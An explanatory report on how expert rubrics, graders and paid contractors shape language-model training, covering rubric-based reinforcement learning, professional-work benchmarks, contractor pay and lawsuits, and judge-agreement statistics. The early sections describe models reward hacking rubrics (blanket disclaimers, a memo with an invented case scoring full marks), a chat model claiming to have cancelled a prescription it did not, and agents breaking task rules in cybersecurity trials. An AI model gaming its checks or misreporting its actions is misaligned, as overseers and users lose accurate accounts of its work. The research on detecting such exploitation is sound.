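A better grader did not solve the problem of missing criteria. The panel preferred the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged the answers without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

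The rubrics' emphasis on what an answer should contain probably contributed. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing facts that an answer should include is easier than listing all the ways it could be wrong. Training raised the share of "contains" criteria that the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other kind fell slightly. HealthBench's physicians wrote more balanced rubrics, with a split of 76.1% to 22.5%, so expert authorship may reduce the problem without removing it.

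Models can exploit safety criteria in the same way. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that rewards answers for advising the user to consult a healthcare provider. A model can satisfy it by adding the same disclaimer to every answer, including those that overlook the danger.

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, that they ran each experiment once and that AI models made the quality judgements. Language models also generated the training rubrics, so the results don't show how badly a model would exploit rubrics that experts wrote and revised.

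*Rubric Dropout*, one of several remedies that appeared in 2026, removes a random part of each rubric at every training step. One step might score a memo on its deadline and advice, and the next on its starting date and claim about negotiations. This makes it harder for the model to raise its score by targeting any one criterion. Removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. A stronger grader that took no part in training gave the resulting models scores up to 3% higher on the hard part of HealthBench and up to 7% higher on ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions. The method can't supply a criterion that nobody wrote, so Memo C would still score 100%.

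*RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubrics and repairs them before training. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) make exploitation easier to study by planting known biases in a grader. They can then see when a model starts to exploit those biases, and test whether a program that reads the training records detects this.

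Developers can also stop training earlier. Mahmoud and colleagues gave the model the rubric and had it write answers, then measured the probability the model assigned to those answers without the rubric. As the model improved, its predictions with and without the rubric became more similar. When this trend stopped, the panel's scores had usually stopped rising too. This check needs no outside grader, but it only detects the grader's mistakes and can't detect what the rubric omits.

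### GDPval

A rubric breaks an expert's judgement into separate criteria, written before anyone has seen the answer. OpenAI's GDPval instead has professionals compare finished pieces of work, which costs far more but lets them consider anything they notice.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. The people who wrote the tasks had an average of 14 years' experience and passed an interview, a background check and a quiz. They based the tasks on their own work, such as legal briefs, engineering designs and nursing care plans. Each task went through at least three human reviews.

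For 220 of the tasks, professionals from the same occupation saw the request and unlabelled pieces of work by people and models, then ranked the work and explained their rankings. The comparison was not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes named itself.

A comparison took more than an hour on average. The researchers collected three answers per task from each model and had three people judge each answer, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. At an hour each, these would take one professional about a working year. The researchers therefore trained a grader model to imitate the comparisons. It agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, while the professionals agreed with one another 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues still don't consider it a full substitute for the professionals.

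In the original results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons with human work. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, according to AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 Thinking Beats Experts in 70.9% of Professional Tasks*. OpenAI has since moved to an internal successor, GDPval v2. In November 2026, the company said GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on GDPval v2 than GPT-6 Astra, IBTimes UK reported.

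A new model may also do worse on such work than its predecessor. Artificial Analysis (2026), a testing company with its own adaptation of GDPval, found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, Astra would win about 44% of direct comparisons with Sol. Astra also took about half as many steps per task.

A win rate doesn't measure how badly a model loses. When other experts looked at tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they called about 3% of its answers catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. A rubric could give such an error a large negative weight or a score of zero, but only if the rubric's author had anticipated the error.

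### APEX and the market for tests

Companies that recruit experts for AI developers also publish tests. Mercor's APEX, for example, covers investment banking, consulting, corporate law and primary care medicine. An extended version from December 2025 has 400 hidden cases, each with source documents and its own rubric.

Mercor has a commercial interest in the results. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), announced $750 million in new investment and described a business that evaluates models and supplies the expertise to improve them. A test that exposes a model's weakness can therefore help Mercor sell that expertise.

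The same interest applies to Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, which counts 208 of 923 US occupations as covered by 29 tests, including APEX. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. The company acknowledges that its choice of tests makes coverage look lower than it is, because the list is incomplete and leaves out tests that models have largely mastered.

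### Simulated workplaces

GDPval's requests give a model most of the information it needs, but at work people often have to find out what matters. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

Newer tests place an agent, a model that carries out tasks by using software, in a simulated workplace. Developers recreate the programs and files that a professional would use, and experts supply realistic assignments and the checks for scoring them. To train an agent, the developer can reset the workplace, let the agent try many times and reward it based on the checks. Foody writes that Mercor bought Deeptune in 2026 because Deeptune's team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practise in.

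A simulated workplace allows checks on what an agent did as well as what it wrote. Under a text rubric, a chat model may get credit for telling a pharmacist that it has cancelled a prescription for ibuprofen, even if it hasn't. In a simulated records system, a program can check whether the prescription is still there.

*InclusionMed* describes one such test, PhysicianBench, in which agents handle 100 cases from 21 medical specialties in a copy of a health records system. The cases have 670 checkpoints in total. A program verifies some of them in the records, and a grader uses rubrics to assess reasoning and documentation. An agent succeeds on a case only if it passes every checkpoint in it. An agent with a 90% chance of passing each of seven independent checkpoints would pass all seven less than half the time.

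This strict scoring is part of why results on long assignments look so poor. Artificial Analysis's AA-Briefcase has projects that would take weeks, with thousands of messages, transcripts and data files. When the benchmark launched, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Weaker models overlooked whole files or produced unusable work. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several sources.

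The research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a test with tasks from 11 fields and a default limit of eight hours per task, on 2 November 2026. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes one task in which the agent has to search about 2,000 files on the purchase of a snack company. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12%. Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), a Turkish report.

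The low scores reflect more than the models' ability. SemiAnalysis said that safety filters had lowered some models' scores, and that GPT-6 Astra would lead if cybersecurity, biology and alignment were left out. The 14 companies that supplied the tasks also sell training data to AI developers, so they too benefit when a test shows a need for more data. In 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials, the agents broke at least one of the task's rules, which would have been hard to learn from written answers.

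### What a rubric keeps and what it loses

A rubric records the requirements an expert can state and how important she considers each one. To test how much this helps a grader, Gunjal and colleagues took answers that medical practitioners had approved and made a worse version of each. Grader models of every size tested picked the approved answer more often when they had the rubric, and the smallest improved most. A rubric is also easy to inspect. If the expert finds that a criterion rewards the wrong thing, she can rewrite it, which she can't do with a reward model's parameters.

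The way an expert combines her criteria is harder to preserve. A lawyer judging a memo decides whether the client can rely on it, rather than adding 5 points for the correct time limit to 3 for good advice and then subtracting 6 for a ruinous mistake. This may be why graders that read the whole rubric and gave one mark produced better models than a weighted sum did.

The rubric may also leave out other parts of her judgement. In Ye and Benton's story-writing experiments, rubrics recovered much less of the possible gain than training on the expert model's full comments did. Making a separate rubric for each story prompt from a few of the expert's gradings barely helped, whereas showing the grader those gradings directly recovered about 35% of the gain. However, rubrics did better than examples when Ye and Benton used one set of instructions for all stories.

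These results may differ from Gunjal and colleagues' because the tasks are different. Much of a good medical answer consists of facts and warnings that a physician can list, but checking a story against a list of what it should contain is a poor way to judge whether it is good. Rubrics are therefore likely to work better where experts can name most of what matters than where they can recognise quality but not define it.

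An expert can also revise the test after reading an answer she didn't foresee. If the lawyer reads Memo C, she can add a criterion that deducts 10 points for an invented case. The next model might then avoid the penalty by citing no cases, and she would have to read its memos to find out.

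## Who are the contractors, and on what terms do they work?

Most people who write rubrics and judge answers aren't employed by the companies whose models they improve. A cardiologist in the United States and a Tagalog speaker in the Philippines may take tasks from the same data vendor at very different rates. These workers are usually freelancers, and their projects may end without notice.

Much of the public evidence about contractors' working lives comes from interviews. Josh Dzieza spoke to more than 30 workers for a March 2026 Verge feature, which Longreads excerpted. Julián Posada, a researcher at Yale, spent six years interviewing workers, mostly in Venezuela. The Argentine news site Infobae summarises his November 2026 essay in Rest of World. People with complaints may be more willing to talk to a journalist or researcher, so these accounts show what happens to some contractors but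 not how often.

### The chain from developer to contractor

An order for data often begins with a weakness in a model. Dzieza describes a typical cycle:

1. A developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry and orders data from a vendor.
2. The vendor recruits chemists, who work until they have produced enough for a batch.
3. The project pauses while the developer tests how the batch affects the model.
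4. The developer orders more, changes its requirements, switches to another vendor or stops.

This cycle explains much of the instability. If new requirements make each task longer, the vendor's quoted price may no longer cover its costs, so it cuts pay or asks people to work faster. The vendor often can't tell the chemists when work will resume, because the developer hasn't decided. A senior employee at one large vendor told Dzieza that AI developers share little information with vendors, so vendors share little with contractors.

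Contractors usually know the project only by a code name and the developer only as "the client". If they work out who the developer is, their contracts forbid them to tell anyone, including colleagues. *Behind the Face of AI* (Clara and B, 2026), a comic by two anonymous trainers in France, identifies the company they work for only as a large social media company. Even the vendor may be hard to identify. Scale AI runs its contractor platforms under other names, Remotasks and Outlier, and said in 2023 that it had made Remotasks separate "to protect customer confidentiality", according to Inc.'s *'It's a Scam.' Accusations of Mass Non-Payment Grow Against Scale AI's Subsidiary* (2024).

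The pharmacist could therefore spend months correcting a model's advice on medicines without learning whether any patient uses it. Under one Mercor agreement, she could say only that she had provided expertise in her field to improve models for "a top AI lab". Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry for about a decade, told Dzieza that this secrecy helps keep pay low because people can't charge more for experience they can't prove.

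Some developers use outsourcing companies whose workers are employees. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, gives the examples of GlobalLogic, whose workers improved Google's Gemini models, and Covalen, which does AI training and other work for Meta in Dublin. According to media reports in September 2025, GlobalLogic workers lost their jobs after raising concerns about pay and conditions. Covalen's workers went on strike in January 2026. Freelancers would find a strike harder to organise because they work from home, often in different countries, and may lose contact when a vendor closes the project's chat.

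### From labelling images to professional judgement

Before chatbots, much of this work was labelling images for self-driving cars, tagging videos and transcribing speech. It required patience and an internet connection but little specialist knowledge, so vendors looked for people who would do it for low pay. MIT Technology Review's *How the AI industry profits from catastrophe* (2022) describes how Venezuela's economic collapse coincided with a surge in demand for labels. Many well-educated Venezuelans with internet access joined labelling platforms to survive. One of them, Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, signed up with the labelling company Appen when she was a student expecting a career in the oil industry, and came to depend on it full-time.

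Posada describes Rogelio, a computer science teacher in Venezuela whose 13-year-old son found they could earn money by labelling pictures of cars and streets. The boy made 18 US cents for a few hours' work, and Rogelio made just over $2 on his first day. A better-paid task, marking objects in people's homes, earned them $20 in one day in December 2020. That task disappeared early in 2021, and the family's earnings then fell below the $5 a week that Hive, one of the platforms, required before paying anything.

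Remotasks followed a similar course in the Philippines, where freelancers told the Washington Post they had once earned as much as $200 a week. After the platform expanded to India and Venezuela in 2021, pay on some projects fell from $10 a task to less than one cent, according to a passage quoted by The Tynan Files. Remotasks ended its hourly programme in Venezuela that year and left Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan in March 2024. Scale AI said it had given three weeks' notice, but later admitted its Kenyan workers never received it because of "operational errors", Infobae reports.

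OpenAI hired the outsourcing company Sama in 2021 to have workers in Kenya label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, so that it could train a filter for such text. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that the workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour.

As chatbots improved, developers needed people who could find mistakes that an ordinary reader would miss. AFP (2025) reported growing demand for knowledge of mathematics, chemistry and less common languages. Business Insider reported that in September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI cut about 500 people, many of them general tutors, from its data annotation team and said it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that by October 2026 experts made up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

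Investors put large sums into the vendors during this shift. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, in a deal that valued the company at about $29 billion. Mercor, which began in 2023 by finding jobs for freelance programmers in India, was worth about $10 billion in October 2025 and $20 billion in November 2026, according to CNA (2026). NDTV (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that Surge AI is worth about $24 billion.

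Foody said in November 2026 that Mercor had more than 100 customers and gross revenue of $250 million in its latest month, a rate of $3 billion a year. These are the company's own figures, and gross revenue normally includes money that a vendor passes on to contractors. Gold (2026), in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, reported for CNN in February that an analyst at the research firm PitchBook valued the whole market for this expert work at $17 billion or more.

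Contractors still do older kinds of work, such as labelling data for self-driving cars. SOMO cites a 2025 investigation in which Filipino workers who did this for Google through Scale AI reported earning less than the legal minimum wage. Chatbots have also created demand for speakers of particular languages, and vendors still pay them according to where they live.

### How many contractors are there?

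Vendors publish large numbers, but they count different things.

| Company or project | Claimed size | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | More than 900,000 | Freelancers on the platform | Reuters' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* (2026) |
| Scale AI | More than 700,000 | People with university degrees on its books | Dzieza, as excerpted by beSpacific |
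| Mercor | About 30,000 | Professionals working in a given week | Dzieza, as excerpted by beSpacific |
| Mercor | More than 5 million | Experts "in our network" | Foody |
| One Mercor project for Meta | About 5,000 | People in the project's chat | Dzieza |
| Remotasks in the Philippines, 2023 | At least 10,000 | Workers, as estimated by former employees | Washington Post, quoted by Pixel Envy's *Behind the ‘A.I.’ Boom, an Army of Workers in ‘Digital Sweatshops’* |

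The five million people Foody's post describes as "getting paid to train frontier AI models" can't all be doing much of that work. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reported in August that Mercor paid 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. Split among five million people, $4 million would be 80 cents each a day. The network probably includes many people who applied or once completed a task, while the 30,000 are those with current work.

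Large networks of freelancers help vendors sell. A customer that suddenly wants organic chemists may choose the vendor that already has hundreds waiting, and the vendor pays freelancers nothing while they wait. According to the Pulitzer Center, investigators analysed thousands of job advertisements from Mindrift, a platform for small tasks. They concluded that Mindrift hired far more people than it had work for, to create an "illusion of scale" that would attract large technology companies. A claimed network of 900,000 freelancers may therefore include many people who want work but get none.

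The figures also can't be added together, because people who run out of tasks at Mercor often sign up with other vendors and may be counted more than once.

### Advertised rates and actual earnings

The most widely quoted rates come from job advertisements, and many give only the maximum.

| Work | Hourly rate | What the figure is | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagalog work in the Philippines, Outlier | $7.50 | Advertised maximum | Infobae |
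| Swahili work in Tanzania, Outlier | $12.50 | Advertised maximum | Infobae |
| Data work in the United States | $15 | Median reported by 160 workers | Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* |
| Tagging Instagram videos, Mercor | $21, then $16 | Pay before and after a change of project | Infobae |
| Software engineering | $120 | Advertised maximum | PYMNTS |
| Condensed matter physics | $170 | Advertised | PYMNTS |
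| Medicine in the United States, Outlier | $180 | Advertised maximum | Infobae |
| Law in the United States | $400 | Advertised to a civil rights attorney | PYMNTS |

The US physician's maximum pay is 24 times the Tagalog speaker's. The gap reflects qualifications as well as location, because Outlier asks cardiologists to invent complex heart cases, check AI-written reports and rank the model's answers, which requires medical training. Cook, in *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour*, therefore overstates the similarity by describing the two as doing "the same work". A fair test of how much location matters would compare what Outlier offers physicians in Manila and in Boston.

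An hourly rate also doesn't show how many hours a person can get or how many of them are paid. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, circe describes a friend, a British mathematics student who set problems for Outlier. The platform advertised $50 an hour, but half his tasks were reviews of other people's problems, which paid $25. He earned nothing for problems the model solved too quickly, and he had first completed two hours of unpaid onboarding. Suppose he then worked ten hours, split evenly between setting and reviewing, and one hour of setting produced only problems that were too easy. He would earn $325 for 12 hours, or about $27 an hour.

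Unpaid waiting lowers hourly pay further. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by a branch of the Communications Workers of America union and the campaign group TechEquity, is based on 15 interviews and a survey of 160 US workers. Two-thirds of those surveyed spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid when there were no tasks. A person paid the median of $15 an hour for 29 hours earns $435 a week. If they also wait eight hours without pay, they average less than $12 an hour.

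The union wants to organise these workers, and the survey may have reached those with the most to complain about. It also covers people, some of them employees, who rate search results for Google's suppliers, so its median pay is a poor estimate of what Mercor pays a lawyer. The survey is better evidence that low pay also occurs in rich countries. A quarter of the respondents relied on public assistance, mainly for food and health care.

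Mercor pays its 30,000 contractors a total of $4 million a day, an average of about $133 each. Hours and rates vary widely. One playwright told Dzieza about making $10,000 a month, while thousands of people on the Instagram project earned $16 an hour when they could get work.

### Getting work and losing it

Applicants to several vendors first talk to an AI interviewer on video. It asks about their experience, and may also assess how clearly they speak and organise their thoughts, according to Bianet, a Turkish news site. Automated interviews are cheap, so vendors have little reason to limit how many people they invite. Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants. Katya, a former journalist who spoke to Dzieza under a pseudonym, applied for dozens of Mercor jobs and got three.

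Once hired, contractors may have to complete unpaid training, and the training isn't always adequate. In the union's survey, 87% said they regularly received tasks they hadn't been adequately prepared for. Several professionals at Mercor complained to Dzieza about contradictory instructions from managers in their twenties who knew little about the professionals' fields.

Katya enjoyed her first project, which involved writing questions, ideal answers and rubrics. It paused two days after she started, and Mercor cancelled it a few days later, while she was saving for a deposit on a flat. *I Work in Hollywood*, a magazine article about screenwriters who do this work, describes a project that its writer expected to last two months at 20 hours a week, or roughly 170 hours in total. It ended after two weeks, when she had worked about 20 hours.

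Work can also disappear while a project continues. Victoria, a communications specialist who spoke to Bianet under a pseudonym, billed 20 hours a week until her vendor tripled the number of people on the project. The larger group took new tasks within seconds. In her final two weeks, she billed three hours and spent many more refreshing the screen without pay.

Pay can fall when a project changes its name. In November 2025, Mercor told about 5,000 people that the Instagram project was ending because its scope had changed. Days later, it invited them to a new project called Nova. The job was the same, but the pay had dropped from $21 an hour to $16, below California's minimum wage. Dzieza reports that Mercor had also removed the support channels and the ability to send private messages, so people had almost nowhere to ask questions. Nearly everyone he interviewed said that demands rose, deadlines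 tightened and pay fell as projects went on.

Contractors have little protection if a vendor decides to drop them. Cook reports that Outlier's terms let it withhold payment during an investigation, keep "some or all amounts accrued" if it finds a violation, and close an account "immediately without prior notice for any reason". According to Posada, Remotasks' 2021 terms contained the same clause on closing accounts, word for word. The pharmacist would be paid far more than Rogelio was, but under much the same contract.

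In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, an Outlier worker in India says they worked about five hours a day for three days and earned about $20 to $30. Outlier then suspended the worker's account for a breach of policy and paid them nothing. People on Data Annotation Tech, Surge AI's platform, often find out that they have lost their jobs when they log in and see no tasks.

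### The vendors' replies and what workers value

Vendors say that critics judge freelance work by the standards of a permanent job. A Mercor spokesperson told Dzieza that contract projects can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who had expected full-time employment. The company says contractors "choose when and how much to work". Scale AI also cites flexibility, according to Eastern Eye, and says that people see the rate before they accept a task. It says the rate depends on their skills, the project and where they live.

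For some contractors, the work is what the vendors promise. Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida, writes tasks about fictional cases for Mercor in the evenings. She earns as much from 20 hours of this work as from 40 hours at her main job, according to El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei*. Alice Chiao, an emergency physician who used to teach at Stanford, told Gold that people will turn to AI for medical information whatever doctors do, and that she wants the answers to be accurate and safe.

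The same terms can suit a physician with a free evening and harm someone who depends on the work for rent. Kozak still has her salary if Mercor pauses her project. Katya had no other income, so choosing her own hours helped her little when tasks appeared without warning and vanished within minutes. Thomas Le Bonniec, who studied Outlier for two years at the French research group DiPLab, told Reuters that people work when the platform wants them to and has tasks available.

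Of the contractors in the union's survey, 52% believed that they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% thought it would replace their own. A linguist told Dzieza that by late 2025 he could rarely find a question that the model got wrong, and his output fell from three or four rubrics a week to about one. His project then ended, and he had been out of work for five months when they spoke.

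### Are they employees?

US law gives employees rights that independent contractors lack, including a minimum wage and overtime pay. Plaintiffs in several lawsuits argue that vendors control their contractors so closely that the contractors are really employees.

In *McKinney v. Scale AI*, filed in San Francisco in December 2024, a former contractor accused the company of taking screenshots of people's computers, cutting their pay when tasks overran its time estimates, and moving them to cheaper projects without notice. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can prove all of the following, as King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million* explains:

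- The company does not control how the person does the work.
- The work falls outside the company's usual business.
- The person runs an independent business of the same kind.

The second condition looks especially hard for a data vendor to meet, since data work is its business. A pharmacist with her own consultancy might meet the third, but that alone would not be enough. King & Siegel is a law firm that represents workers, so it has an interest in presenting these claims as strong.

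No court has decided in this case whether the workers were independent contractors, as Scale AI and the other defendants maintain. The defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million without admitting that they broke the law. The settlement covers people who worked for Scale AI while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. The court approved it provisionally and held a hearing on final approval on 30 October 2026, but the judge had not ruled by 17 November, according to Infobae. Lawyers could receive up to about $4.2 million, which would leave about $8.3 million before other costs. If 10,000 people shared that sum, each would receive about $830.

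Bianet says the settlement also covers psychological harm from disturbing material. King & Siegel describes the claims about that harm as a separate lawsuit, in which Outlier workers said they had to write prompts about violence and abuse without enough support.

The US Department of Labor also investigated Scale AI but dropped the investigation in May 2025, on the same day that a former worker filed another wage claim, according to Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit*. The decision did not clear the company, and it left the matter to private lawsuits.

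*White v. Mercor*, a lawsuit in Texas, alleges that Mercor wrongly classifies lawyers, doctors and engineers as contractors. According to the complaint, the company sets their rates, controls their hours, watches their screens and deducts time before paying them. Mercor asked the court to send the claims to individual arbitration, where a private arbitrator would hear each person's case separately. That would make it harder for contractors to sue together over sums too small to justify hiring a lawyer each. The court issued an order on this request and on a motion to dismiss on 12 November 2026, but its text was still not public on 16 November. Mercor's customers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, are not defendants.

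The European Union's Platform Work Directive, which member states must put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires them to presume that a person who works through a digital platform is an employee when the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work. If the platform disagrees, it has to prove otherwise. The directive covers online work as well as deliveries and taxi rides, and requires a human, rather than a program, to decide whether to suspend or close a worker's account. Its effect on Outlier will depend on what each country counts as control. It won't help contractors in Kenya or the Philippines, and a vendor could respond by sending more work there.

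### Disputes over workers' data

Vendors collect a lot of information to confirm who is working and for how long. In spring 2026, a security breach involving another company exposed recorded job interviews, facial data and screenshots of workers' computers held by Mercor, Bianet reports. Contractors filed several federal class actions, which Bindley (2026) covered for the Wall Street Journal that April in *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*. The courts would still have to decide whether Mercor broke the law by collecting the data or by failing to protect it well enough.

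On 27 October 2026, the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. It alleges that up to 19 trackers monitor Outlier's workers, including some that record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab found that the data could be used to reconstruct a video of a whole work session. noyb also objects to repeated identity checks using documents and video of workers' faces. Four workers asked for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026, and noyb says that none received an answer.

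Reuters' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers* reported that Scale AI rejected the claims the next day as "unfounded and inaccurate". The company said it uses standard tools to verify identities, prevent fraud and calculate pay. It acknowledged a tool that records screen activity on certain projects, but said contractors agree to it and switch it on themselves.

The complaints are allegations, and regulators will have to establish which trackers run on which projects. Even if Scale AI's account is correct, the contractors' consent may not be valid, because EU data protection law requires consent to be freely given, and a contractor who can't take a project without switching on the recorder may have no real choice. But the vendor needs some way to tell whether the pharmacist read both replies before choosing one.

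## How far do judges agree, and what do they favour?

Even careful contractors often disagree about which of two replies is better. In the projects that OpenAI and Anthropic described between 2020 and 2022, two judges agreed in roughly 63% to 77% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected if both chose at random. Developers treat agreement as a sign of quality because they seldom have a correct answer to check against, but people can also agree by chance or because they share a mistake.

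### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa is the usual way to allow for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two judges each choose A half the time and B half the time, they will agree on 50% of comparisons by chance. An agreement rate of 73% then gives a kappa of 0.46.

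Correcting for chance agreement matters most when comparing rates from different kinds of task. Ziegler and colleagues found that contractors and researchers picked the same Reddit summary only 38% of the time. They chose the best of four, so chance agreement was 25% and kappa was about 0.17. That is poor, but not as bad as 38% looks next to 73%.

A high agreement rate can also mean little when one verdict is rare. Suppose the pharmacist and a colleague each check 100 replies for dangerous advice. Each flags five, with no overlap. They agree on the other 90 replies, a rate of 90%, but on none of the flagged ones. Chance alone would give 90.5%, so kappa is slightly below zero. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts checked a model's labels on 25 records of AI research work. They agreed 92.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.067 because they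 judged nearly all the labels correct.

Kappa can understate agreement in such cases, because judges have few chances to agree about rare faults. A variant called PABAK assumes that both verdicts are equally common, and would give the two pharmacists 0.80. The measures differ so much here that a reader also needs to know how often each verdict occurred. As a rule of thumb, *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) cites 0.60 as an industry standard for strong agreement, and adds that many texts require 0.80.

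### The rates compared

Careful selection does not guarantee high agreement. For *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, researchers recruited 16 contractors who had university degrees and had passed a qualifying test by getting at least nine of ten easy comparisons right. On the real comparisons, each agreed with the others 67% of the time on average, and between 59.5% and 74.3% depending on the type of task. In *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024), contractors chose which of two texts better suited a target outcome, and they agreed barely more than they would have by chance.

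Several studies report agreement between experts. Experts judged automatically written literature surveys in *DeepSurvey* (2026) and suggestions for improving software in *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026). In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), two experts sorted people's personal questions and the models' answers into categories. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional support from chatbots on qualities the study calls Soothe, Reframe and Endorse.

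In the table, kappas marked "about" follow from the raw rate if every verdict is equally common.

| Who agreed | What they judged | Agreement rate | Kappa | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors with each other | Better of two summaries | 72% | about 0.44 | Stiennon and colleagues |
| Screened contractors with each other | InstructGPT's answers | 73% | about 0.45 | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* |
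| Unscreened contractors with each other | InstructGPT's answers | 77% | about 0.55 | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* |
| Contractors with each other | Better of two answers | 67% | about 0.34 | *HREF* |
| Contractors with each other | Text that better suits an outcome | | 0.17 | *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* |
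| Contractors with researchers | Best of four summaries | 38% | about 0.17 | Ziegler and colleagues |
| Contractors with researchers | Better of two summaries | 77% | about 0.54 | Stiennon and colleagues |
| Contractors with researchers | Choice between two chat replies | 63% | about 0.26 | *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* |
| Researchers with each other | Better of two summaries | 73% | about 0.46 | Stiennon and colleagues |
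| Experts with each other | Literature surveys | | 0.70 | *DeepSurvey* |
| Experts with each other | Software suggestions | | 0.72 | *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* |
| Experts with each other | Categories of questions and answers | | 0.68 and 0.72 | *LLMs as Oracles* |
| Experts with each other | Emotional support | | 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40 | *What Users Cannot See* |
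| Experts with each other | Labels on AI research work | 92.6% | 0.07 | *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* |

The experts' kappas are mostly higher than the contractors', but this doesn't show that experts are better judges, because sorting a question into a category is a different task from choosing the better of two good answers. The experts' agreement also varied within a single study. On Endorse, kappa was 0.40, and with only 60 double-rated items the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64.

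Judges agree less often when the two answers are close in quality. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other on about 80% of the easiest comparisons and about 65% of the hardest, which were between two summaries from the same model. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. Some of the original disagreement must therefore have come from oversights or different readings of the task, although part of the increase may be due to one person giving way. If a developer's model improves until all its answers are good, agreement may fall even though the judges are as careful as before.

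Anthropic, which had not chosen its contractors for agreement, measured the 63% rate on about 320 comparisons that its researchers suspected were unusually hard. On the same comparisons, its largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the contractors did, even though it had learned only from contractors' choices. A model trained on many people's choices can average out some of their individual mistakes.

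On some tasks, grader models now agree with experts almost as well as experts agree with each other. In *DeepSurvey*, the average kappa between the grader and an expert was 0.65, which was 0.05 below the figure for two experts. Such comparisons can make a grader look better than it is. *What Users Cannot See* compared its graders with the average of two experts' ratings, and warns that averaging removes some of each expert's quirks. A grader can therefore agree with the average more closely than the two experts agree with each other, even if it is not a better judge than they are.

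### From agreement to accuracy

Under strong assumptions, an agreement rate reveals how often judges are right. Suppose that each comparison has one correct answer, that both judges pick it with the same probability p, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

This gives p = 0.84, so each judge is right about 84% of the time. A majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

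p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.93

Paying for three judgements instead of one would thus cut the error rate from 16% to 7%.

This model could explain why the majority vote of three contractors matched Stiennon and colleagues on only 77% of comparisons, rather than the 81% expected if the researchers were never wrong. If two judges agree 72% of the time, each would be right 83% of the time, and a majority of three would be right 92% of the time. If the researchers were also right only 83% of the time, the majority should match them on 78% of comparisons.

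However, the fit cannot rule out mistakes that everyone shares, because contractors and researchers who make the same mistake count as agreeing. The equation for p has a second solution, 16%, because two judges who are usually wrong would agree just as often as two who are usually right.

Suppose that in one comparison in ten, every judge is misled, for example by a widely believed error about ibuprofen. The judges all agree on those comparisons, so if they agree on 73% overall, they agree on only 70% of the rest. Each judge is then right on 82% of the rest and 73% of all comparisons. A majority of three is right on 82% of all comparisons, instead of the 93% expected without shared errors, and even a thousand judges could not raise that above 90%.

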